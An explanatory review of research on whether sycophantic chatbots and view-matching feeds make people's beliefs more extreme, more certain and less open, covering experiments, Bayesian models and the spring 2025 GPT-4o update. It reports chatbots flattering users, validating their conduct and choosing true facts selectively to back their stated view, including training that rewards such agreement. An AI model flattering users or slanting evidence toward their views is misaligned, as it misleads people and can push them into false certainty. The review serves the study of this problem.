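# Does AI that keeps agreeing with people make their beliefs more extreme and their minds less open?

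## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

Many people now get their news, opinions and advice through software that tends to favour what they already like or believe. A recommender system picks and ranks the posts, videos or articles a person sees, usually based on their past behaviour, so it tends to show them more of what they already like. Chatbots such as ChatGPT often tell users that they are right. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system agrees with, validates or flatters a user beyond what the evidence warrants.

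Some researchers fear that AI's constant agreement changes people's beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues warn of AI "echo chambers" that leave people with more extreme attitudes and too much confidence in them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds that people who keep getting uncritical praise may start to disregard feedback that contradicts it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same worry about choices, that validation would push people toward more extreme versions of what they were already inclined to choose.

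The claim is that agreement from AI makes people's positions more extreme, makes people more certain of them, and makes people less open to opposing views. Any one of these effects can occur without the others. A person can become more certain of a moderate view, or move to a more extreme position and still welcome objections. In experiments, one outcome often changes while another does not, so it is especially important to define each one.

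### Extremity and certainty

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable view of something, though Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, also count neutrality as an attitude. Attitude extremity is how far a person's stated position lies from the midpoint of the scale, in either direction. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* gives the example of a scale from 1 to 7, where scores of 5 and 7 are both favourable, but 7 is more extreme because it is further from the midpoint of 4.

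People's views can become more extreme while the average view stays the same. Suppose two people rate their support for a gun control law from 0 to 100, and one starts at 30 and the other at 70. Each talks to a chatbot that agrees with them, and they end at 27 and 73. The average is still 50, so a researcher who looked only at the average would find no change. But each person went from 20 points from the midpoint to 23, so extremity rose by 3. Suppose the chatbot instead argues for the law to both of them, and this ordinary persuasion moves them to 33 and 73. The average then rises by 3, but average extremity stays at 20 because one person moved toward the midpoint as far as the other moved away.

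In the first case, the gap between the two people grew from 40 points to 46. Conlon and Schwardmann call a growing gap divergence and a shrinking gap convergence. They ask people which way they are leaning, let some of them chat with an AI, and then compare the gap between the two camps' final decisions with the gap among people who had no chat. Divergence and extremity usually rise together, but not always. Someone who moves from 40 to 70 becomes more extreme, going from 10 points off the midpoint to 20, but has changed sides rather than become entrenched.

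Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of their position, whatever it is. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, researchers asked people how far their position on gun control, among other issues, was something they were "certain about" and "sure you are correct about", on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". *Values and attitude certainty* splits certainty into clarity (knowing what one thinks) and correctness (believing that it is the right thing to think). Talking a question through with almost anyone might raise clarity, so a rise in certainty after a chat isn't necessarily a bad sign. It also isn't the same as overconfidence, which requires a standard for how confident the person should be, and abortion and gun control have no established correct answers to provide one.

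None of these measures covers dislike of the other side, which political scientists call affective polarization. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) sensibly measured people's stance on an issue separately from their animosity toward opponents.

### Three forms of openness

Openness to opposing views is harder to pin down, because people can be open in one way and closed in another.

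The most familiar form of open-mindedness is willingness to listen, which psychologists call receptiveness. Julia Minson and Frances Chen define it as a willingness to "access, consider, and evaluate" contrary opinions in a fairly impartial way, according to the Shorenstein Center's *New study on receptiveness to opposing views*. In *Why Won't You Listen to Me?*, they and Catherine Tinsley developed an 18-item questionnaire to measure receptiveness and checked the answers against behaviour. People with higher scores chose to take in a larger share of material from the other party's senators, and reported less mind wandering during a speech they disagreed with, relative to one they agreed with.

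A person can be skilled at stating the other side's case without enjoying it. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people in the UK, from both sides of debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, to give three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitated reason passed if people who held the view agreed with it about as strongly as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. Around 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. In an American version, *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, each party's supporters also imitated the other's convincingly.

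Brand and colleagues also measured readiness to admit that the other side's case has merit, by asking people how far they agreed that their opponents "have good reasons for their position". People who passed the imitation test were clearly more willing to grant this on veganism (an estimate of 1.14) but barely more willing on Brexit (0.08), so a person could argue the opposing case well and still give it almost no credit. In a private quarrel, the nearest equivalent is admitting fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked people how far they felt "in the right" in a conflict and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

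Many studies use a questionnaire on intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Brand and colleagues are suspicious of such questionnaires because hardly anyone wants to describe themselves as arrogant or closed-minded. Their objection applies especially to null results. If humility scores stay the same after people use an agreeing chatbot, we know that people describe themselves as they did before, but not how they would respond to an opponent's argument.

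### How software agrees, and why chatbots lean that way

A recommender system agrees with users by moving other people's articles up a list. A chatbot writes its own text, so it can write an argument for a position that nobody has ever published, tailored to the message the user just typed.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in what evidence the user sees. In its model, a sycophantic chatbot chooses examples as if the user's beliefs were correct, when it should choose them to reflect the world as it is. The resulting sample is biased even if every example is true.

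A chatbot can also validate a user while contradicting what they said. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". They counted explicit endorsements of what users had done or planned to do, and found that 11 leading models gave them 49% more often than people did.

Training explains much of why chatbots agree with people. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers typically collect human judgments about which of two answers is better. A second model learns to predict those judgments as a score, called the reward, and further training shifts the chatbot toward high-scoring answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, agreeable answers tend to score higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training makes a model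 endorse more false beliefs. Under light training, it happens when answers that endorse the user's mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under heavier training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores may be enough to cause it, even if agreeable answers don't score higher on average.

In their formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favors higher-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a model endorses a certain false belief half the time, and each endorsement scores one point more than a correction, training raises the share of endorsements from 50% to 73% with β at 1, or to 88% with β at 2. If the model started out endorsing the belief only 1% of the time, the share would still be under 3% with β at 1. The increase in percentage points is therefore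 largest where the model's answers were already mixed.

An update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT at the time, became a public example of sycophancy in spring 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

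OpenAI also explained why it went ahead with the launch. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users. This is a company's early diagnosis of an update that combined several changes, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs data contributed. But what happened looks a lot like the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe.

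### Compared with what?

Testing whether agreement causes any of the feared changes requires an experiment. The better ones randomly assign people to chatbots, so the groups start out alike on average. Many are also preregistered, meaning that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data and so cannot quietly pick the most striking result afterwards. Researchers often express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, a 3-point difference on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 is a d of 0.2.

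A before-and-after change in a single group is weak evidence that a chatbot caused it. Batista and Griffiths had people try to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, and among 105 who used a chatbot with no special instructions, confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first round and the third. The chatbot may have caused the rise, but three rounds of any activity might have had the same effect. Telling which requires a comparison group, and the choice of group determines what the experiment tests. Researchers usually start with an agreeing chatbot, which they have instructed to affirm the user's view, and they can compare it with any of four alternatives.

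| Comparison group | What people in it get | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging chatbot | Researchers instruct it to question the user's view or argue against it | Does it matter whether a chatbot agrees or disagrees? |
| Neutral chatbot | Researchers instruct it to present several perspectives without taking sides | What does active agreement add to a balanced conversation? |
| Default chatbot | No instruction to agree or disagree, so it behaves much as consumer products do | What would more agreement add to what people already get? |
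| No conversation | No chatbot at all | What does an agreeing chatbot do to someone who would otherwise think alone? |

Suppose people end up 5 points more extreme after talking to an agreeing chatbot than after talking to a challenging one. Agreement may have pushed the first group up by 5, or it may have done nothing while the challenge pulled the second group down by 5. We can't tell which happened from this comparison, and only the first would be a reason to worry about agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this point against the conflict experiments of Cheng and colleagues, which compared a chatbot that endorsed the user's conduct with one that disapproved of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, which they left out because people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

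To make a chatbot neutral, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had one model write a reply and a second pass remove any remaining validation. They gave their agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and style. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who talked to the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. Without the neutral group, it would have been easy to conclude that agreement makes people more certain.

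Comparing people who talked to an agreeable chatbot with people who had no conversation doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the chatbot also supplies facts, arguments and a few minutes of attention to the topic, any of which could change people's views. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues partly addressed this in their political experiments by having the control group chat about owning cats and dogs. This controls for the act of chatting, but not for the time spent thinking about politics.

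The most useful comparison for everyday life is between a default chatbot and no conversation, since that is the choice people actually face. The table leaves this comparison out, and it can give a different answer from the others. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, notes that in the first political experiment the agreeing chatbot made attitudes more extreme, while the same model without instructions did not do so significantly. But a result for a default chatbot applies only to the version in use on the date of the test, because a company can change a model without renaming it. GPT-4o, for example, behaved differently on 26 April 2025 than it did a week later.

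## Why would agreement make anyone more certain or more extreme?

Comparison groups can show whether agreement changes people's beliefs, but not why. Psychologists studied this question long before chatbots existed, mostly by measuring the opinions of small groups of like-minded people before and after they talked. More recently, researchers have built mathematical models of a person talking to an agreeable chatbot. Their results differ, and much depends on whether the person knows that the chatbot flatters them.

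### Agreement between people

Early experiments asked people what an imaginary person should do when choosing between a safe option and a risky one with a better payoff. People recommended more risk after a group discussion than before it. But in later experiments, groups that leaned toward caution at the start became more cautious. In general, discussion moved people further in the direction they already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, counted more than 200 studies that had found it in groups whose members all leaned the same way.

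Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published one of the best-known examples in 1969. French students privately rated statements about Charles de Gaulle on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed them in small groups until they agreed on a shared rating, and then rated them privately again. Another set of students did the same with statements about Americans. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude report in *Group-Induced Extremization* that the average opinion of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 before the discussion to 1.18 after it, while the average opinion of Americans, already negative, fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The shifts persisted in the private ratings, so the students weren't just going along with the group. But the shifts were modest, and both averages stayed closer to neutral than to the end of the scale.

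A group's average can become more extreme while its members become less so. In an example from Lamm and colleagues, four people start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, for an average of +1.5. If the one dissenter moves to 0 and nobody else changes, the group average rises to +2, but the members' average distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 2. Lamm and colleagues suspected that dissenters giving way to the majority explained much of the early evidence, though not all of it, since individual positions had also become more extreme in one study. A conversation between one person and a chatbot has no dissenting minority, so the group experiments most relevant to chatbots are those that tracked individuals who all started on the same side.

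Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed that people in like-minded groups become more extreme because they hear new arguments. Each person knows only a few of the arguments on each side of an issue. Someone who leans in favour of a policy might know four arguments for it and two against. In a group of similar people, everyone mostly contributes arguments in favour, so this person might leave knowing eight for and three against, and has good reason to be more favourable. Burnstein and Vinokur tested this by giving people new arguments without revealing what the other group members thought. Attitudes still shifted, so the shift didn't depend on knowing that others agreed.

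The main rival explanation is social comparison. Many people like to think they are a little better than average in whatever way their group admires. When they discover that others share their opinion more than they had realised, they take a more extreme position to stay ahead. This explanation has experimental support too, because people's attitudes sometimes became more extreme after they saw only the spread of other people's answers, without any discussion or arguments.

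The two explanations predict opposite results when a group is evenly split. If people compare themselves with their own side, the two halves should move apart. If they respond to arguments, the halves should move together, because each hears reasons it didn't know. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the halves converged strongly. The usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The halves converged less on popular topics, which fits the second explanation because people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

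Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that persuasive arguments were enough to explain why attitudes polarize. They defended this view in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* against Sanders and Baron, who thought that social comparison motivates the shifts and arguments mainly facilitate them. In 1995, Brauer and colleagues reported that psychologists generally accepted both explanations.

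If the arguments account is right, a chatbot that only tells users how insightful they are should barely change their beliefs, because it gives them no new arguments. A chatbot that finds three more reasons for their view should make that view more extreme, and one that flatters them while mentioning an objection they hadn't considered might make it less extreme. Rathje and colleagues tested facts and validation separately in one of their political experiments.

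Agreement can affect people even when it comes with no argument. *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996) reports four studies of what happens when people learn that others share their judgment. College women's ratings of people's attractiveness became more extreme when others agreed and less extreme when others disagreed. Dental patients rated the comfort of the dentist's chair more extremely after another patient or the dentist agreed with them. In a third study, people whose views received support donated more to charity and were more confident in their opinions.

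The fourth study looked at whether confidence explains the rise in extremity. People may hedge when they are unsure, and agreement may remove the need to hedge. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* found that people's own choices were more extreme than the choices they predicted others would make, apparently because they were more certain of their own. In the corroboration study, a statistical analysis of the links between the measures also supported this explanation. But one result suggests that confidence is not the whole explanation. When people had seen the person they were rating only briefly, agreement and disagreement had a larger effect than usual on their confidence, but not on the extremity of their ratings.

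### Hearing oneself say it

People in a discussion also state their own opinion, often several times, and this might affect them regardless of what anyone says back. To separate the effects of speaking and listening, Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into 35 groups of four who were on the same side of five political issues, such as national health care or cuts to the military budget. The students met in pairs 15 times. In each meeting, one student spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue while the other listened, and then they swapped. Each student spoke about some issues as many as six times and others never, and how often they spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

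At the end, the students rated the issues on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answer is 14 points from the midpoint. Adjusted for their starting positions, their answers averaged 5.81 points from the midpoint on issues they had discussed and 4.84 on issues they hadn't. Each time a student stated a view, it became about 0.09 points more extreme, or roughly half a point over six statements. Each time they heard someone else's view, the increase was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The two estimates are too close to show that speaking matters more than listening. Each additional person they heard from added about 0.21 points, which fell just short of statistical significance.

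The recordings are more relevant to chatbots. Brauer and colleagues coded the conversations in 16 groups, chosen because speaking had an especially large or small effect in them. The effect was larger in groups whose members reused each other's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). The link was a little stronger when listeners repeated the speaker's arguments back than when the speaker adopted theirs. The quality of the arguments didn't explain this. Because the sample was small and deliberately unrepresentative, they ran a second experiment, telling some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so. Repeated statements made attitudes more extreme in the first set of groups than in the second.

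A chat with an agreeable chatbot can closely resemble the discussions in which this effect was largest. The user types an opinion, the chatbot rephrases it approvingly, and the user elaborates. But a chatbot is a single source, and in this experiment hearing from several people seemed to matter more than hearing the same person several times. A rephrasing from software also may not mean as much to people as one from a classmate.

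### Evidence that starts from the user's guess

All of these explanations involve some quirk of human psychology, such as a wish to stand out or a habit of dwelling on one's own reasons. But in Batista and Griffiths's model, even a perfectly logical person becomes too certain because of one mistaken assumption about where the evidence comes from.

Suppose a user thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with evidence in favour, and the user believes such a reply is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the user should then double the odds. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1, so the first reply raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second such reply raises the user's estimate to 86%, and a third to 92%.

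A second user knows that the chatbot would say something supportive whether or not the claim was true. Its agreement is then equally likely either way, so this user stays at 60% however many times it agrees. The first user also reasons correctly, but from a mistaken belief about the chatbot.

The user at 92% is more certain but not closed-minded. Three equally strong arguments against the claim would halve the odds three times and bring the user back to 60%. If people who talk to agreeable chatbots also start dismissing objections, something else must be causing it.

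Batista and Griffiths put the argument in general form. The user has seen some initial data d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user then tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*, and the chatbot replies with new data d₁. An honest chatbot ignores h\* and draws d₁ from the way the world actually works. A sycophantic chatbot draws it from

p(d | h\*),

which is the data we would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this, and updates as if d₁ were independent evidence:

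p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the user multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by how well it predicted the new data, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Repeating this many times with an honest chatbot leads to the truth, provided the truth is among the hypotheses the user is considering. If the chatbot is sycophantic, the data contains no information about the world beyond what the user already believed.

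Oddly, this leaves the average belief in a population unchanged. Suppose 150 people all think a claim is 60% likely to be true, and they voice their beliefs in proportion, so 90 tell the chatbot that the claim is true and 60 tell it that the claim is false. The chatbot shows each person a piece of evidence drawn as if what they said were true. If the claim were true, two thirds of the evidence would support it, so 60 of the first 90 people see supporting evidence and 30 see opposing evidence. If the claim were false, only a third of the evidence would support it, so 20 of the other 60 see supporting evidence and 40 see opposing evidence. The 80 people who see supporting evidence go up to 75%, and the 70 who see opposing evidence go down to about 43%. The average across all 150 is still exactly 60%.

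The algebra explains why this always happens. The chance that a user receives a particular d₁ is found by taking each hypothesis the user might state, and adding up the chance of stating it times the chance of d₁ under it:

Z(d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀).

But Z(d₁) is also the number that the user divides by when rescaling the probabilities. So when we average the user's new belief over everything the chatbot might send, Z(d₁) appears once on top and once underneath, and cancels:

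average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ Z(d₁) × [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Z(d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The sum here runs over every possible d₁. Since the average doesn't change in one round, it doesn't change in any later round. Yet each person keeps receiving evidence that fits what they have been saying, so each becomes steadily more sure either that the claim is true or that it is false. If the conversations in the example go on long enough, about 60% of people become certain that it is true and about 40% become certain that it is false, regardless of whether the claim is true.

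Average belief stays the same only because people in the model state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. Real users may be more likely to state the view they lean toward. If all 150 people told the chatbot that the claim was true, 100 would see supporting evidence and 50 would see opposing evidence, and average belief would rise to about 64%. So a shift in the average wouldn't refute the main idea, that people mistake a reflection of their own view for new evidence about the world.

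### A guessing game with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people online that a hidden rule determined sets of three numbers, and gave 2-4-6 as an example. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. Before the second and third rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

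The rule was that all three numbers were even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it can't reveal the mistake. Testing 2-8-14 can reveal it, because that sequence fits only the true rule.

One chatbot gave sequences that fitted the person's guess, and another gave sequences that broke it. A third used a prepared list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. A fourth was told to praise the person's thinking enthusiastically, but not which sequences to choose. The fifth, a default chatbot, had no instructions about praise or sequences.

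People who saw random sequences found the rule most often, in 29.5% of cases. The rate was 14.1% with sequences that contradicted their guess, 11.8% with the enthusiastic chatbot, 8.4% with sequences that fitted their guess, and 5.9% with the default chatbot. Confidence rose in the two groups that found the rule least often, by 9.5 points with sequences that fitted their guess and by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with sequences that contradicted their guess and by 56.8 points with random sequences.

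The large gap in discovery rates between random sequences and the default chatbot is the best evidence for the model, because random even numbers are an unbiased sample from the true rule. The enthusiastic chatbot was explicitly instructed to flatter, yet its users found the rule about twice as often as the default chatbot's users. Batista and Griffiths don't report a test of that difference, but in this game the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

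Some of the other comparisons are weaker. People found the rule less often when the chatbot confirmed their guess than when it contradicted it, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent in their effect on confidence. But they counted any difference of less than 11.3 points as equivalent, which is about twice the default chatbot's entire effect of 5.4 points, so a chatbot that didn't change confidence at all could also have passed. Most of the 62-point gap in confidence between the default and random groups comes from people losing confidence when their guess failed, and very little comes from the default chatbot raising anyone's confidence.

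People who saw random sequences also dropped out more often. Of these, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People who quit may have been the most frustrated, so the remaining groups aren't strictly comparable. The uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if the count of who found the rule left out the same 16.1%, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of people who saw random sequences would still have found it.

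It is harder to tell how far the result carries over to real beliefs. The typical participant spent 5.4 minutes on a number puzzle for $1.10, and had no reason to care whether the rule involved even numbers. Batista and Griffiths note that people hold political and social beliefs more firmly, which might make those beliefs harder to shift, but chatbots may also be more likely to avoid giving offence on such topics. Unlike most political questions, the puzzle has a right answer, so growing more confident in a wrong guess counts as overconfidence.

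### Spirals of belief in ideal reasoners

Batista and Griffiths leave open what happens when a chatbot is only sometimes sycophantic, or when users suspect it of sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated both cases in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain reports of people who, over long conversations with chatbots, became convinced of outlandish things, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

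Their model concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps. First, the user states one of the two answers, with a probability equal to their confidence in it. The chatbot then looks up two facts, each of which points toward the right answer 60% of the time and toward the wrong one otherwise. Next, it picks something to tell the user. Finally, the user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

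The chatbot has a probability π of saying whatever will best support the answer the user just voiced, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. So π is 0 for an impartial chatbot and 1 for one that always panders. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at eleven values of π. Users start at 50%, and a conversation counts as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the wrong answer at any point. Each message shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so reaching that level takes at least 12 more messages for the wrong answer than for the right one.

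When users trusted the chatbot completely, spirals were very rare at π = 0, clearly more common at π = 0.1, and reached 50% of conversations at π = 1. In that last case, the user learns nothing about the world from the chatbot and becomes certain of one answer or the other depending on chance early in the conversation, as in Batista and Griffiths's model. When Chandra and colleagues replaced the sycophantic replies with made-up claims unrelated to the user's opinion, users still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot, but less often than with a sycophantic one at every level of π.

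Preventing the chatbot from making things up helped, but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which true facts to report. In the model, an impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time, so over many rounds the user drifts toward the truth. But suppose the user voices the wrong answer, and the chatbot reports a true fact that supports it whenever it can. It has two facts to choose from, and the chance that at least one of them is misleading is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, so most of the true facts this user hears point the wrong way.

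Next, Chandra and colleagues gave users full knowledge of how such a chatbot works. The users didn't know how often theirs pandered, but they could estimate this rate, π, from its replies while they were trying to answer the question. If it kept agreeing with whatever they said, they learned to discount its replies. Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. From 0.6 upward they declined again, because users soon notice when a chatbot agrees with everything.

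Surprisingly, when the two remedies were combined, informed users were more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot that stuck to the facts than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth is harder to detect. They compare the informed user to a judge who knows that the prosecutor presents only evidence that helps the case. A clever prosecutor can still raise the conviction rate, because the judge can't ignore all the evidence without losing the useful information in it.

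The paper's title makes the danger to ideal reasoners sound greater than it is. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% and has an accurate picture of how evidence reaches them has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer, whatever the chatbot's strategy. The informed users know the strategy but have to guess at π, so their risk can be higher than this at some values of π. Averaged over all the values they considered possible, though, it can't exceed about 1%, compared with 50% for trusting users of a chatbot that always panders. The most dramatic results therefore come from users who reason perfectly from a false belief about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases are sometimes small, but reply that a tiny fraction of a billion users is still many people.

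They also argue that an ideal reasoner marks the upper limit of how robust real people could be. That seems doubtful for the trusting users in the model, because a stubborn person who ignores chatbots altogether would reason worse than they do but be much safer. Real users also have friends, doctors and newspapers, while the simulated ones hear only from the chatbot for 100 rounds. The simulations establish that sycophancy could cause spirals without any irrationality, but not how often it does.

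### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann reach a more hopeful conclusion. They use their own model to explain why people in their experiment ended up closer together after talking to a measurably sycophantic chatbot. In the model, two people lean in opposite directions on a question that has a best answer. The chatbot has an imperfect estimate of that answer, s. It balances pleasing each person against reporting s accurately, so it shifts its message by an amount β toward that person's side. Someone who leans up hears s + β, and someone who leans down hears s − β.

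Neither person knows β exactly, but they know how much flattery chatbots use on average, β̄. They subtract that amount from the message and then move part of the way toward what is left. If w is the weight they give to the advice, from 0 to 1, and Δμ is the gap between them at the start, then the gap changes by

w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ].

Suppose the two people start at 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chatbot's actual estimate is 50. It shifts its messages 5 points toward each person's view, so the first person hears 45 and the second hears 55. Both expect 5 points of flattery and correctly work out that the actual estimate is 50. Each gives that estimate a weight of one quarter, so they move to 35 and 65. The gap between them shrinks from 40 to 30, exactly as it would have without the flattery.

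If the chatbot shifts its messages by 15 points while people still expect only 5, they mistake the extra 10 points for real evidence on their side, and the gap shrinks only to 35 points. Flattery would push them apart only if it exceeded what they expect by more than 20 points, half the original gap. People who expect no flattery are easier to mislead because they count every point of it as evidence. A 25-point shift would leave them 42.5 points apart.

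Conlon and Schwardmann's model differs from Batista and Griffiths's in assuming that people correctly anticipate how much chatbots flatter on average. Batista and Griffiths assume that people don't anticipate it at all. Chandra and colleagues simulated both kinds of user, and sycophancy did far less damage to those who anticipated it.

Discounting alone doesn't make people converge, though, because a user who sees through the flattery and learns nothing else keeps the same belief, like the one who remained at 60%. People converge in Conlon and Schwardmann's model because each message also contains the chatbot's honest estimate, which is the same for both sides. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the reply depends only on what the user said, so even a user who fully understood this would learn nothing from it. Real chatbots presumably fall between the two models, since they can draw on a great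 deal of information about the world but also slant their replies toward the user's view.

The optimistic and pessimistic results for informed users conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot could bring most people's beliefs closer together and still leave a few people badly mistaken. Conlon and Schwardmann predict how the gap between beliefs changes on average, while Chandra and colleagues count the rare individuals who end up badly wrong. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, informed users also moved toward the truth on average, unless the chatbot pandered so much that they stopped learning from it.

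The evidence is mixed on whether real users discount flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more after chatting than less frequent users did, as we would expect if people learn from experience how much to discount. But the experiment didn't assign anyone to be a frequent user, and the frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may just have put more weight on the advice. Chandra and colleagues cite less encouraging evidence. Some people in interview studies said they stopped taking a chatbot seriously once they noticed that it always agreed, but others accepted the agreement as valid or even welcomed it. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals made the news, kept spiraling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

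Subtracting flattery is also much harder in practice than in the model. A user can correct for praise that is always 5 points too warm, but correcting for a list of true facts with the awkward ones missing is harder because the user has to guess what the chatbot left out. The right correction also changes whenever a company changes its chatbot. People who were used to ChatGPT in early April 2025 would have subtracted too little when the more flattering version of GPT-4o arrived later that month. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right, an update like that does the most damage in its first days, before users have learned to expect the extra praise.

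## Do recommender systems that match people's views make them more extreme?

Like an agreeable chatbot, a one-sided feed can mislead people who mistake its selection of posts for a fair sample. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two concerns, filter bubbles and rabbit holes. In a filter bubble, software keeps showing people material like what they have already chosen. In a rabbit hole, the material also becomes more extreme over time.

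Researchers have tested these ideas on tens of thousands of people. Making a feed match its users' views more or less closely for weeks or months barely changed their positions on political issues, though it sometimes slightly changed how much they disliked the other side. The main exception is an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which the algorithm moved some users' positions to the right. Researchers did not report how any of the experiments affected people's certainty.

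### How a feed comes to match its user

Platforms mostly rank posts by how likely the user is to click, like, comment or keep watching, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. This requires no information about politics. If someone clicks more often on articles from liberal newspapers, a system that predicts clicks will rank those articles higher.

The user's choices and the software's predictions then reinforce each other. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of posts from their own side and 5% of posts from the other side, and a crude algorithm fills each day's feed in proportion to the previous day's clicks. If the feed starts out evenly split, their own side makes up 67% of it on the second day, 80% on the third and 89% on the fourth. The user's taste hasn't changed, so a lopsided feed isn't evidence that anyone's views have shifted, although it might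 later shift them.

People also click on things that make them angry, so a feed ranked by predicted engagement may show them views they disagree with. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which sensational posts and posts hostile to the other side drew more engagement. A feed can therefore show people many posts from their opponents, but mostly sensational or hostile ones. Some of the experiments below changed how closely a feed matched its users' views, and others changed how hostile its posts were.

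The best measurement of what the algorithm adds to people's own choices comes from an experiment on Facebook. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) recruited 37,494 American users through ads in early 2018 and randomly assigned them to be offered subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets (such as MSNBC), up to four conservative ones (such as Fox News), or none. About half of those offered outlets subscribed to at least one, and Facebook's algorithm then decided which of the outlets' posts they saw.

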